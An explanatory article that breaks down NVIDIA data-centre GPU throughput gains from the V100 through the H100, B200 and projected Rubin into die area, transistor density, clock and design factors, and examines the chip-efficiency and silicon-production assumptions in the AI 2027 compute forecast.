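# Forecasting AI chip performance: separating process gains, larger dies and efficiency per unit of silicon

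## What sets an AI chip's speed, and how can a gain be split into factors?

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor that does the arithmetic of machine-learning models far faster than a general-purpose processor can. The best-known examples are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that the American company NVIDIA sells for data centres. Each generation performs more operations per second than the one before, and people who forecast AI progress want to know how long this will continue. They usually approach the question by splitting past gains into factors. Some of the improvement comes from a better manufacturing process, some from a larger area of silicon, and the rest from the chip's design and the use of numbers stored in fewer bits. Forecasters separate these factors because each has its own limits and reaches them at a different time.

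Chips are of interest for the computing power they supply. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) count better GPUs among the key causes of the AI boom, along with better algorithms and larger datasets. They cite estimates that the computing demand of large models doubles every 6 to 10 months. The amount of arithmetic used to train a model equals the number of chips, times the peak speed of each, times the share of that peak the software achieves, times the running time. For example, ten thousand H100s, NVIDIA's flagship of 2022, running for 90 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand A100s, the flagship of 2020, would perform about 1 × 10²⁵ under the same conditions.

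Forecasting what AI developers could train in three years requires performance estimates for chips that nobody has built yet. The AI 2027 compute forecast of April 2025, for instance, predicted the performance of NVIDIA's Rubin chip before its release. The data for such forecasts is public. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, keeps a dataset of more than 180 accelerators, with performance and die size taken mostly from the makers' datasheets. Forecasters often measure a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.

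### What the chip computes

Most of the work in an AI model is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and a model stores what it has learned in very large matrices of numbers called weights. To process an input, the chip multiplies an input number by a weight, adds the product to a running total, and repeats this many billions of times. Each such step, called a multiply-add, counts as two operations. A chip's throughput is the peak number of arithmetic operations it can perform per second. Throughput is measured in FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second), and one TFLOP/s is a trillion FLOP/s.

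A GPU is fast because it does many of these steps at once. NVIDIA divides its chips into processor blocks called streaming multiprocessors, or SMs. Since 2017, each SM in its data-centre chips has contained tensor cores, which are circuits for multiplying small matrices. Each first-generation core took two four-by-four matrices and performed 64 multiply-adds in one cycle of the clock, the signal that synchronises the chip.

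The headline speed of an AI chip is calculated from its specifications, not measured by running a program. For example, the A100 has 108 streaming multiprocessors, each capable of 1,024 multiply-adds per cycle on 16-bit numbers, and a clock of 1.41 GHz, or 1.41 billion cycles per second (NVIDIA, 2020). Each multiply-add counts as two operations, so the chip's speed is 108 × 1,024 × 2 × 1.41 billion, or 312 trillion operations per second, which the specification sheet lists as 312 TFLOP/s.

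Real programs fall short of peak throughput. The peak is calculated from the boost clock, which Del Sozzo and colleagues point out a GPU can hold only for a limited time before it exceeds its rated power and overheats. Programs also wait for data. Between the A100 and the H100, peak throughput rose about 3.2-fold but the rate at which the chip can read its memory rose only about 2.2-fold, so work that depends on memory gained less than the peak figures suggest. The H200, a later NVIDIA product, is an H100 with more and faster memory, according to Lockwood, whose website collects hardware specifications. Its peak throughput is the same, so the measure that forecasters mostly use doesn't capture the improvement. Forecasters still use peak figures because they exist for every chip and mean the same thing each time.

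### Wafers, dies, packages and nodes

NVIDIA designs the chips discussed here, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. TSMC uses light to print many copies of the same circuit onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, then cuts the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies, each holding one copy. The printing machine can expose only about 800 to 860 mm² at a time, and this reticle limit caps the size of a single die. The A100's die measures 826 mm² and the H100's 814 mm², so both are about as large as a die can be.

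Customers buy a chip as a package that contains the processor die and its memory. The memory is in separate stacks of dies beside the processor, which the 826 and 814 mm² figures exclude. Since its Blackwell generation in 2024, NVIDIA has also put more than one processor die in a package, so the total processor area can exceed the reticle limit. For these packages, "the area of the chip" can mean the area of one processor die or of all of them, and the answers to many questions depend on which is meant.

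Dies of this size nearly always have defects, so NVIDIA builds in spare SMs and disables the faulty ones. The H100's die has 144 SMs, of which 132 are enabled in the main version, and the A100's has 128, of which 108 are enabled.

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, such as TSMC's N7 (used for the A100) or 4N, a variant that TSMC customised for NVIDIA (used for the H100). The number in the name used to be a length on the chip in nanometres, but it no longer is, and it does not compare well across companies. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues, 2019) restricts its analysis of process sizes to TSMC's chips because manufacturers tend to measure the size in different ways. A newer node has smaller transistors, the tiny switches that make up every circuit, so it fits more of them into each square millimetre (a higher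 transistor density). Smaller transistors usually also switch faster or use less energy per switch. A designer can use that benefit to increase speed or to reduce power, and this choice causes much of the difficulty in splitting a gain into factors.

### Number formats and sparsity

A chip's throughput depends on the number format, which is the way it stores each number. BF16 and FP16 use 16 bits per number, FP8 uses 8, and NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses 4. An 8-bit format is much coarser than a 16-bit one because 8 bits allow only 256 distinct values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits. Moving from 16 bits to 8 also halves the data to store and move and, according to NVIDIA (2022), doubles throughput on the H100. AI models work surprisingly well with coarse numbers, and developers have moved steadily to shorter formats.

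Sparsity doubles the figure again. From the A100 onward, NVIDIA's tensor cores can skip multiplications by zero if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Sparse throughput figures assume that all the weights fit this pattern, while dense figures count every multiplication. In 2020 NVIDIA described how to fit a trained model to the pattern by removing the least useful weights and then training the rest a little more. It found almost no loss of accuracy when the finished model ran, but it called the use of sparsity in training, where most of the early demand for such chips lay, an active research area. Dense figures are safer for comparison, and everything below uses them unless it mentions sparsity.

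The H100 reaches 3,958 TFLOP/s in FP8 with sparsity, which is 12.7 times the A100's 312 TFLOP/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic. When both chips are measured in dense 16-bit arithmetic, the H100 is 3.2 times as fast. Both ratios are calculated correctly, but the larger one includes a doubling from the shorter number format and another from sparsity, which can be mistaken for hardware gains.

### An identity with four factors

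With format and sparsity fixed, throughput breaks into four factors:

throughput = die area × transistor density × clock frequency × operations per transistor per cycle

The product of area and density is the number of transistors. Multiply by the operations that each transistor contributes per cycle, on average, and the result is the work the chip does in one cycle. Multiply by cycles per second and it is throughput. (Leave out the area, and the other three factors give throughput per square millimetre, which is called performance density.)

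This is an identity, so it is always true. The last factor is calculated rather than measured, by dividing throughput by the number of transistors and by the clock frequency, so it includes whatever the other factors miss and any errors in them. For the A100 it comes to about four operations per cycle for every million transistors. The figure is low because the transistor count includes parts of the die that do no 16-bit arithmetic: 40 megabytes of cache, the circuits that communicate with memory and other GPUs, units for 64-bit arithmetic, and twenty disabled SMs.

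The total gain between two chip generations is the product of four ratios, each the new value of a factor divided by the old. The percentage changes in the factors do not add up to the total gain, because each improvement also multiplies the others. From the A100 to the H100, area fell by 1%, while density rose by 50%, clock frequency by 30% and operations per transistor per cycle by 65%. These changes sum to 144%, but throughput rose by 217%.

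Adding the improvements one at a time doesn't help, because the gain attributed to each depends on the order. Under the identity, giving the A100 the H100's transistor density and changing nothing else adds 155 TFLOP/s, but removing that same improvement from the finished H100 takes away 329 TFLOP/s.

Logarithms remove the problem, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

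ln(throughput ratio) = ln(area ratio) + ln(density ratio) + ln(clock ratio) + ln(operations-per-transistor-per-cycle ratio)

Dividing each term on the right by the total on the left gives shares that add up to 100%, whatever order the factors are taken in. A doubling inside a fourfold gain gets a share of one half, since a fourfold gain is two doublings. A factor that shrank gets a negative share, so the other shares add up to more than 100%.

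### From the A100 to the H100

According to NVIDIA's launch articles, the A100 has 54.2 billion transistors on an 826 mm² die, and the H100 has 80 billion on 814 mm². That is 65.6 million transistors per square millimetre for the A100 and 98.3 million for the H100.

Published throughput figures for the H100 differ partly because some assume sparsity. At launch, NVIDIA listed a preliminary 1,000 TFLOP/s for dense 16-bit arithmetic. Its later datasheet lists 1,979 TFLOP/s with sparsity for the main version, the SXM. Half of that is 989.5, which matches Lockwood's dense figure of 989.4 to within rounding.

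The H100's clock speed is hard to establish from published sources. NVIDIA's H100 whitepaper lists 1,410 MHz for the A100 but has only a note for the H100 that the value was not final. TweakTown's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 GPU specs upgraded* later reported at least 1,982 MHz. That figure fits the chip's ordinary 32-bit cores. At that clock and two operations per cycle, 16,896 of them give the datasheet's 67 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s). But in the H100's generation, Hopper, the tensor cores have their own boost clock, as Del Sozzo and colleagues note. It can be calculated from the advertised tensor throughput of 989.4 TFLOP/s. Each H100 SM does 4,096 operations per cycle, twice as many as an A100 SM, so 132 SMs reach that throughput at 1,830 MHz. At 1,982 MHz they would reach 1,072 TFLOP/s, more than NVIDIA advertises.

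| | A100 | H100 | Ratio | Natural log | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput, 16-bit dense (TFLOP/s) | 312 | 989 | 3.17 | 1.154 | 100% |
| Die area (mm²) | 826 | 814 | 0.99 | −0.015 | −1.3% |
| Transistor density (millions per mm²) | 65.6 | 98.3 | 1.50 | 0.404 | 35.0% |
| Clock frequency (GHz) | 1.41 | 1.83 | 1.30 | 0.261 | 22.6% |
| Operations per million transistors per cycle | 4.08 | 6.76 | 1.65 | 0.504 | 43.7% |

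Die area contributed nothing to the H100's gain, as expected, since both dies are near the reticle limit. Denser transistors account for about a third of the gain and the faster clock for a bit less than a quarter. The largest share comes from the remainder, a 1.65-fold rise in operations per transistor per cycle. Carelessly using 1.98 GHz as the clock speed would have lowered the remainder to 1.53 and added the difference to the clock's share, without any obvious sign of error.

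One step is weak evidence for the next, though. The gain in the previous step, from the V100 of 2017 to the A100, had very different sources. Dense 16-bit throughput rose 2.5-fold, from 125 to 312 TFLOP/s. The transistor count rose from 21.1 to 54.2 billion on a die of nearly the same size (815 against 826 mm²), so density rose 2.53-fold, slightly more than throughput did. The clock fell from 1.53 to 1.41 GHz, and operations per transistor per cycle rose by only 5%. A forecaster in 2020 who knew the H100's area and density in advance, and assumed that clock speed and operations per transistor per cycle would change by the same ratios again, would have predicted a gain of about 1.4 times instead of the actual 3.2.

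### Counting blocks instead of transistors

There is another way to divide the same gain, and NVIDIA uses it. Throughput is also the number of SMs, times the operations each performs per cycle, times the clock. From the A100 to the H100 the number of SMs rose from 108 to 132, a factor of 1.22. Work per SM per cycle doubled, and the clock rose 1.30-fold. These multiply to 3.17, the same gain as before. (NVIDIA adds one more doubling for the switch from 16-bit numbers to FP8 and so arrives at "approximately 6x".)

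This is a weaker check on the table than it looks. The 1.83 GHz was derived from the SM count and the work per SM, so the product had to match. NVIDIA's own statement that higher clock frequencies brought approximately a 1.3-fold improvement does provide separate support.

In logarithmic shares, this version attributes 17% of the gain to the extra SMs, 60% to the doubled work per SM, and 23% to the clock. The table attributes 44% to design, rather than 60%, because it separates out the extra transistors used to double the work per SM. The H100 has about 606 million transistors per working SM and the A100 about 502 million, so NVIDIA doubled the work per SM with 21% more transistors. Dividing 2 by 1.21 gives 1.65, the remainder in the table.

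From the V100 to the A100, work per SM per cycle also doubled, and an account by blocks would again credit the gain to design. But this doubling took nearly twice as many transistors per SM (502 million, up from 264 million), which the new process supplied. An account by transistors shows the difference between the two doublings, which is a good reason for a forecaster to prefer it.

About a sixth of the remainder, on the logarithmic scale, comes from the larger share of SMs that NVIDIA could or chose to enable. NVIDIA sells the A100 with 84% of its SMs working and the H100 with 92%. Since the transistor counts cover the whole die, including disabled parts, this alone raises operations per transistor by a factor of 1.09. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute the gap between full and working SM counts at least partly to manufacturing defects, and people don't usually count a better yield of working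 SMs as chip design.

### Who gets the credit for a faster clock?

Forecasters want to know what caused the gain, but the table shows only which factors it appeared in. Hardly any of the four factors has a single cause.

Transistor density is what a new process node most directly improves, but it can also differ between chips made on the same node. Sun and colleagues, with data on 1,929 GPUs from 2000 to 2019, found that density varied little among GPUs made on the same process. But Lynskey, in *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*, a set of presentations on a personal website, reports a larger difference between two more recent NVIDIA chips on the same node. The H100 has 98.3 million transistors per square millimetre, and the AD102 die has 125.5 million, or 28% more. Lynskey attributes this to the area the H100 uses for 64-bit arithmetic, full-rate tensor cores and the connections to its memory.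 If this is right, part of any rise or fall in density from one AI chip to the next reflects what the designers put on the die.

The source of a gain in clock frequency is far more ambiguous. In its article on the H100, NVIDIA credits TSMC's 4N process with allowing a higher frequency, better performance per watt and more SMs than the A100 had. It also describes the die as having a "higher frequency design". These can both be true, because engineers can make a circuit run faster by breaking its work into shorter steps, and smaller transistors let it run faster without that redesign. If a chip does both, we can't tell from its clock frequency alone how much each contributed.

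Speed also depends on power, because running the same circuit at a higher frequency takes more electricity. Throughput equals power times operations per unit of energy, which gives a different way to split a gain. The H100 is rated at 700 watts and the A100 at 400, so the H100 draws 1.75 times the power. It also does 1.81 times as many operations per joule. By this split, nearly half of the H100's gain came from using more power.

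That overstates the case, because NVIDIA also sells the same die in a lower-power version. The H100 PCIe, a card for ordinary servers, has a rated power of at most 350 watts, less than the A100's. With 114 working SMs, it reaches about 756 TFLOP/s (half the sparse figure in NVIDIA's datasheet), or 2.4 times the A100's throughput. These numbers imply a clock of 1.62 GHz. The 1.30-fold rise in clock frequency therefore consists of a factor of 1.15 that was available without extra power and a factor of 1.13 that came with the 700-watt version, which is close to an even split on a logarithmic scale.

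This comparison is about as close to a controlled experiment as public data allow, but the two versions use different memory and have different numbers of SMs sharing the power, and the clocks are rated values rather than measured ones. NVIDIA reported that the 350-watt card delivers 65% of the 700-watt version's performance on a set of ten applications, whereas the ratio of their peak throughputs is 76%. Slower memory probably explains some of the shortfall, but the card may also be unable to hold its rated clock at 350 watts. If so, extra power accounts for more of the gain than the even split assigns to it. The comparison also doesn't show whether the part of the gain that didn't come from extra power, the 1.15, came from TSMC's process or NVIDIA's engineers.

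Sun and colleagues called frequency the most important driver of GPU performance, after finding that it tripled from about 600 MHz to 1.8 GHz. They based that ranking on comparing trends in charts, without computing shares, and they looked at ordinary cores in GPUs of every kind, most of them for gaming. The ranking no longer holds for AI chips. Between the V100 and the H100, dense 16-bit throughput rose 7.9-fold while the tensor cores' clock rose only 20%, which makes the clock's share of the gain about 9%. In Sun and colleagues' data, clocks rose as processes shrank, which suggests a cause. But the rated power of the fastest GPUs also doubled over the same years, from around 150 to around 300 watts, so the older data don't separate the effects of process and power either.

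The remaining gain is also hard to attribute to process or design alone. Every multiplication uses energy, and a chip can run only as many multipliers as its power supply and cooling allow. A process that lowers the energy per operation lets a designer fill more of the die with tensor cores. This raises operations per transistor, which looks like a design improvement. But design can save energy too. NVIDIA says that the H100's tensor cores need up to 30% less power to deliver the numbers they work on, and a designer can use the saved power to run a faster clock.

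So two competent forecasters can start from the same table and disagree about how to classify the clock gain. One reasons that faster transistors make faster clocks, and attributes the clock's share to the process, along with density's. The process then accounts for 58% of the H100's gain, a factor of 1.94, and design for 44%, a factor of 1.65. The other accepts NVIDIA's description of a higher-frequency design and attributes the clock's share to design. The process then accounts for 35%, a factor of 1.50, and design for 66%, a factor of 2.15. In both cases, a small negative share for area makes up the difference. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, and the choice doesn't affect the total for the H100 itself, which is a factor of 3.17 either way.

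Whether the gain in clock speed is credited to the process or to design makes a large difference when forecasting a chip that does not exist yet. Suppose NVIDIA has to stay on the same process for two generations, and design keeps improving at its A100-to-H100 pace. A forecaster who credits the clock gain to the process would expect design alone to raise throughput 2.7-fold over those two generations, while one who credits it to design would expect 4.6-fold. Testing the A100's design on the 4N process at 400 watts, or the H100's on N7, would help decide between them, but NVIDIA sells neither.

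## How did the AI 2027 forecast break down the expected gain?

AI 2027 is a scenario of very fast AI progress that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. To estimate how much computing power the scenario's leading AI company could have, Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) projected the world's stock of AI chips to the end of 2027. Dean estimated that the world had about 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 and would have 100 million in December 2027, which is growth of about 2.25x a year. He split this into 1.35x from chip efficiency, meaning more computing power from each unit of silicon, and 1.65x from chip production, meaning more silicon. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which projects each world region's share of computing power, draws heavily on Dean's model.

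### From the B200 to Rubin

The efficiency estimate is based on three NVIDIA chips. Dean put the H100 at 1,000 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and the B200, a Blackwell chip, at 2,500. Dean expected Rubin to be the widely used flagship by 2027 and to reach 6,000, or 2.4 times the B200's throughput. The gain would come from a 1.2-fold increase in die area, a 1.7-fold improvement from replacing TSMC's N4 process with N3, and a 1.1-fold improvement from everything else.

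The factors 1.2, 1.7 and 1.1 multiply to 2.24 rather than 2.4. A gain of 2.24 times would put Rubin at about 5,600 TFLOP/s, roughly 7% below the expected throughput. Rounding could explain the gap, since 1.24, 1.74 and 1.12 round to the same three factors and multiply to 2.42.

"Die size" in this forecast means the total area of the processor dies in a package. Dean put the B200 at twice the H100's area and Rubin at 1.2 times the B200's, so Rubin would have 2.4 times the H100's 814 mm², or about 1,950 mm². Two equal dies would each measure about 977 mm², well above the reticle limit. The 1.2 factor therefore implies a third die, or smaller dies next to the main pair.

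The 1.7 for the new process is the largest factor and has the least supporting calculation. Dean expected most of it to come from denser transistors but did not break it down further.

The factor of 1.1 comes from comparing the B200 with the H100. The B200 has 2.5 times the throughput on twice the area, and TSMC makes both chips on N4-class processes. Dividing 2.5 by 2 leaves a 1.25-fold gain that neither area nor a new node can explain. Dean cut this to 1.1 for Rubin, reasoning that NVIDIA would find fewer improvements of this kind while also changing process.

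The unexplained gain of 1.25 depends on which Blackwell product is used for the comparison. Epoch AI lists 2,200 TFLOP/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic for the B200, and 2,500 for each GPU in the GB200, a module that joins B200 chips to an NVIDIA general-purpose processor. With 2,200, the unexplained gain is only about 1.1, and Rubin at 6,000 would be 2.7 times the B200 instead of 2.4. This choice doesn't affect the rest of the model, which uses only the 6x gain from the H100 to Rubin.

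### Six times the speed on 2.4 times the silicon

The production half of the model already includes the extra silicon in larger dies, so Dean excluded die area from the efficiency half. Rubin would have 6 times the H100's throughput and 2.4 times its area, or 2.5 times the throughput per unit of silicon. Over three years, that is a gain of 1.36x a year (the cube root of 2.5), which Dean treated as matching a historical trend of 1.35x.

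(The number 2.4 appears in the forecast with three unrelated meanings: Rubin's throughput relative to the B200, Rubin's area relative to the H100, and the efficiency of the average chip made in 2027 relative to the H100. It is easy to mix them up.)

The smooth annual rate combines two very uneven steps. Throughput per unit of area rises 1.25-fold from the H100 to the B200, then doubles from the B200 to Rubin (2.4 / 1.2 = 2). If the second step were only the product of the named factors (1.7 × 1.1 = 1.87), the total gain would be 2.34-fold and the annual rate 1.33x, so the unexplained 7% noted above has little effect on the supply forecast.

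The choice of three years matters more. Dean counted from 2024, when the H100 was the widely adopted flagship, to 2027. But the same forecast has the H100 at peak use in 2023–2024 and Rubin at peak use in 2027–2028, and the midpoints of those periods are four years apart. Release dates also give about four years: Epoch AI dates the H100 to September 2022, and Dean expected Rubin to enter mass production in late 2026. A 2.5-fold gain over four years is 1.26x a year, which makes the projection look like a slowdown rather than the continuation of the trend that the three-year count suggests.

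Part of the gain also comes from higher power, as it did for the H100. Dean assumed that a data centre needs 1,000 watts at peak for each H100 and about 3,300 for each Rubin, including everything around the chip. Rubin would therefore do about 1.8 times as much arithmetic per joule and use about 1.4 times as much power per unit of silicon. Multiplied together, these give the same 2.5-fold gain that the forecast calls efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, about a third of that gain comes from using more power per unit of silicon.

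### From one chip to the world's supply

The supply model multiplies two numbers for each year:

performance density multiplier × total chip area = H100-equivalents produced

The multiplier is the throughput per unit of area of the average AI chip made that year, with the H100 set to 1. The model measures area in H100-sized dies and throughput in Total Processing Performance (TPP), a measure from US export rules. TPP is trillions of operations per second times the bits in the number format, using whichever format gives the highest result. The H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format, so its TPP is about 15,800. The model counts a chip as AI-relevant if its TPP is at least 4,000 and its TPP per square millimetre is at least 4, a threshold that Dean set just below the A100.

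| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance density of the average chip (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Chip area produced (millions of H100-sized dies) | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| H100-equivalents produced (millions) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| H100-equivalents in existence (millions) | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |

The third row is the product of the first two, allowing for rounding. For 2025, 1.22 × 9 million is 11 million. The match is worst for 2026, where 1.64 × 16 million is 26 million but the table has 25 million. In most years the stock in the last row grows by a little less than the year's production, presumably because Dean assumed that a chip stays usable for only about four years.

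Silicon area grows 4.5-fold between 2024 and 2027, or 1.66x a year, close to the stated 1.65x. Multiplying the 1.35x annual gain from better chips by the 1.65x from more silicon gives 2.23x, which Dean rounded up to 2.25x. On a logarithmic scale, better chips account for 37% of the growth and more silicon for 63%, so it makes sense to examine the production estimate first when challenging the total.

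That estimate starts from two limits on AI chip output. One is advanced packaging, the step that joins the processor dies to their memory, and the other is high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory dies. Dean expected raw capacity for both to double each year, faster than the 1.6x that the suppliers planned. Dean then divided the doubling by 1.2 because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make. The result is 1.67, and the estimate uses 1.65.

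Wafer supply was not a constraint in this model. Dean estimated that TSMC made 2.5 million wafers on its N5 and N3 processes in 2023, enough for 70 million working H100-sized dies. He estimated that AI chips used about 2 million of those dies, or 3%. (The table lists 3 million for the same year, which would be 4%.) The 25 million dies projected for 2027 would take 36% of the 2023 capacity.

Dean expected both rates to fall. After 2027, wafers would begin to run short and production growth would drop to around 1.25x a year. In a later discussion with another forum user, Vladimir, Dean suggested long-run rates of about 1.3x a year for production and 1.2x for efficiency, or roughly 1.55x combined. *recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025), a set of notes written to update the AI 2027 timelines, projects that growth in the computing power used for training will slow from 4.5x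 a year to that combined rate between 2028 and 2031.

### From the best chip to the average chip

The 2.5-fold gain is for NVIDIA's flagships, but the table is for the average of all AI chips made in a year. Dean assumed that the flagships and the average improve at the same rate. By the forecast's estimate, NVIDIA supplied about 60% of AI computing power in 2023 and 2024, and rival chips such as Google's TPUs depend on the same advances in TSMC's manufacturing.

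The assumption is reasonable for the growth rate over many years, but the level in a given year is harder to defend. The average starts below the H100, at 0.66 in 2023, because NVIDIA was still shipping many A100s, which have about 31% of the H100's throughput per square millimetre. It then rises smoothly by 1.35x a year, while actual chips improve in jumps. The table's average for 2026 is 1.64. On Dean's figures, a B200 scores 1.25 and a Rubin 2.5, so Rubins would have to make up about 31% of the silicon produced that year, even if all the rest went into B200s. Yet in the forecast, Rubin enters mass production only in late 2026. Unless other companies' chips were far ahead of the B200 per unit of area, the 2026 average is too high. An average of 1.25 would lower that year's production from 25 million H100-equivalents to 20 million.

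Dean deliberately set the 2027 figure above the trend. Another year of 1.35x growth would raise the average from 1.64 to about 2.2, but Dean entered 2.4. The extra 9% accounts for AI systems helping to design chips, as they do by then in the AI 2027 scenario. Dean kept this allowance small because gains in chip efficiency keep getting harder and because AI companies would use most of their automated research for other purposes. The allowance adds 5 million H100-equivalents to the 2027 total, so removing it, as a reader who rejects the scenario might, lowers the final stock by only 5%.

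Dean expected the improvement to come mostly from a wave of chips specialised for inference (running finished models), but this seems inconsistent with the figures for a chip of this kind that the forecast describes elsewhere. That chip would use as much silicon as 60 H100s and supply the throughput of 100, giving it 1.67 times the H100's performance density. The average would reach 2.2 times without such chips, so making more of them would pull it down. Their strength is reading memory, which one chip would do as fast as 200 H100s, but the table doesn't count memory speed.

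### Does 1.35x a year match the historical trend?

Dean supported the chip-by-chip estimate by noting that it agrees with "Epoch AI's historical trend of 1.35x per year". That trend probably comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), in which throughput doubles every 2.3 years (1.35x a year) and energy efficiency doubles every 3.0 years (1.26x a year). Dean credits Epoch AI with both rates, and the 1.26x points to the 2023 study because Epoch AI had a faster figure for energy efficiency by October 2024 (*Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, 2024).

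The series in that study measures throughput per chip, without dividing by area. Epoch AI's more recent series, the most likely alternative source, is also per chip and grows 36% a year in 16-bit arithmetic. So the forecast compares a projected gain per unit of silicon with a historical gain per chip. Per chip, the projection is 6x in three years, or 1.82x a year, far above the 1.35x trend.

The 2023 trend also measures a different kind of arithmetic from the 16-bit tensor-core operations in which Dean compared the H100, the B200 and Rubin. It covers 32-bit operations on the ordinary cores of 45 accelerators. Epoch AI had 16-bit tensor-core data for only eight chips and gave no growth rate for them. Rates vary a good deal with such choices. When Epoch AI launched its hardware database, it estimated that raw operations per second grew by only about 20% a year, with tensor cores and shorter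 number formats adding to that.

The error from the area mismatch depends on how much chips grew during the period the trend covers. If they stayed the same size, throughput per chip and throughput per square millimetre rose at the same rate, and the comparison happens to be sound. NVIDIA's flagships stayed about the same size from 2017 to 2022, but the study starts in 2010 and includes other makers' chips. If average area had grown by, say, 5% a year, the trend per unit of silicon would be 1.29x a year. Growing at that rate for three years, the 2024 average of 0.9 would reach 1.9 in 2027, and production would be 48 million H100-equivalents, against 55 million at the baseline rate.

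These problems don't invalidate the estimate for Rubin, because Dean built it from the H100, the B200 and the expected change of process, without using the trend. But the historical trend can't independently confirm the estimate, because it measured something else. The 1.35x therefore depends mainly on the factor of 1.7 for N3 and the decision to count three years rather than four.

Sales data since the forecast can test its total. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5x a year. Dean's table has annual production growing 2.2x in 2025 and 2.3x in 2026, so the forecast was somewhat low on growth. The comparison is inexact because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* defines an H100-equivalent by 8-bit throughput, which matches TPP only for chips whose 8-bit format has the highest TPP or ties for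 it. Even if the total is about right, the split could be wrong, because more silicon than expected would offset chips that improved less than expected.

### A rival breakdown: 1.4 times 1.4

Vladimir had broken down the step from Blackwell to Rubin differently in a comment on the AI 2027 scenario. Blackwell's dies were already close to the reticle limit, and a Rubin rack would hold the same number of dies, so area would add nothing. Transistor density would rise from about 130 million per square millimetre on the 4-nanometre process to about 180 million on the 3-nanometre one, a factor of 1.4. Better energy efficiency would allow a faster clock, for perhaps another factor of 1.4 and a total gain of about 2. NVIDIA had already announced a larger gain for Rubin in FP8, but Vladimir expected only a twofold gain in 16-bit arithmetic, which takes more transistors.

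Dean, posting as romeo, replied that the forecast also had a gain of about 2.0x after adjusting for die size, though it attributed the causes a little differently. He added that the forecast did not incorporate NVIDIA's March 2025 announcements, which gave more details of Rubin.

| Blackwell to Rubin, 16-bit | Dean | Vladimir |
|---|---|---|
| Die area | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| New process | 1.7, mostly density | 1.4 from density |
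| Clock frequency | not separated | 1.4 |
| Other changes | 1.1 | none |
| Product of the factors | 2.24 | 1.96 |
| Total as stated | 2.4 | 2 |
| Stated total per unit of area | 2.0 | 2 |

The two forecasts agree if the stated total of 2.4 is divided by 1.2, but Dean's named factors without area give 1.87. The forecasts also differ on the chip a customer would receive, which would reach 6,000 TFLOP/s in Dean's and about 5,000 in Vladimir's. This difference doesn't affect the supply model, because a Rubin with 5 times the H100's throughput on twice the area has the same 2.5-fold advantage per unit of silicon as one with 6 times the throughput on 2.4 times the area.

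In the four-factor identity, Vladimir's version keeps operations per transistor per cycle unchanged and relies on a faster clock. Recent history gives this little support, since the clock fell with the A100 and rose by only 30% with the H100. A 40% rise from the H100's clock would mean about 2.6 GHz. The second 1.4 makes more sense as a guess at the gain from using less energy per operation, whether NVIDIA used the saved energy for a faster clock or for more multipliers.

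Dean's and Vladimir's breakdowns imply different gains for a successor to Rubin on the same N3 process. On Dean's figures, that chip could still improve by a factor of 1.1 to 1.25 per unit of silicon through changes other than the process. Vladimir's two factors both come from the move to N3, so they give no reason to expect a further gain before the next node.

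## Why divide a chip's performance by its die area?

Forecasters divide performance by die area because they often predict chip production as an amount of silicon. Total computing power is then the area produced, times the throughput of each unit of area. The supply table in the AI 2027 forecast, for example, has 25 million H100-sized units of processor silicon in 2027. Suppose TSMC turned all of it into Rubins as Dean expected them, with 6 times the H100's throughput on 2.4 times its area. There would be 10.4 million Rubins, equal to 62.5 million H100s. Dividing by area first gives the same answer: 6 / 2.4 is 2.5, and 2.5 times 25 million is 62.5 million. (Dean's table has 60 million because it uses the average chip of 2027, which scores 2.4 instead of 2.5.)

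Multiplying 25 million by 6 without first dividing by the 2.4-fold growth in die area gives 150 million H100-equivalents. That is 2.4 times too high, because the 25 million and the 6 both count the extra silicon in larger dies.

The 6 is the right multiplier for a forecaster who counts packages, since 10.4 million packages times 6 is also 62.5 million. The mistake is to apply a gain per package to a supply measured in area, which is easy to do because people call both packages and units of area "chips". Dean's table, for instance, gives area in units of an "H100-sized chip".

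The same mistake is harder to spot in growth rates. Dean's figures imply an improvement per package of 1.82x a year. Multiplying this by the 1.65x annual growth in silicon gives 3.0x, but the correct rate is about 2.25x. Forecasters might attribute a difference of this size to ordinary disagreement, but over three years it compounds to a factor of about 2.4.

### From the H100 to the B200

Area matters most in the step from the H100 to the B200, when NVIDIA stayed on N4-class processes but went from one large die to two. The table covers both the ordinary B200 and the faster version in the GB200 module.

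| Dense 16-bit arithmetic | H100 | B200 | B200 in the GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput (TFLOP/s) | 989 | 2,200 | 2,500 |
| Processor die area (mm²) | 814 | about 1,630 | about 1,630 |
| Throughput per mm² (TFLOP/s) | 1.22 | 1.35 | 1.54 |
| Gain per package | 1 | 2.22 | 2.53 |
| Gain per mm² | 1 | 1.11 | 1.26 |

A B200 has more than twice the throughput of an H100, but only 11% to 26% more per square millimetre of silicon, depending on the version. On a logarithmic scale, the doubling of die area accounts for 87% of the gain in the ordinary version and 75% in the faster one. Area contributed nothing to the gain from the A100 to the H100.

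The B200's area in this table is Dean's round figure of twice the H100's. The true area can't be much larger, because a single die can't exceed about 858 mm². Two dies of that size would lower the gains per square millimetre to 1.05 and 1.20.

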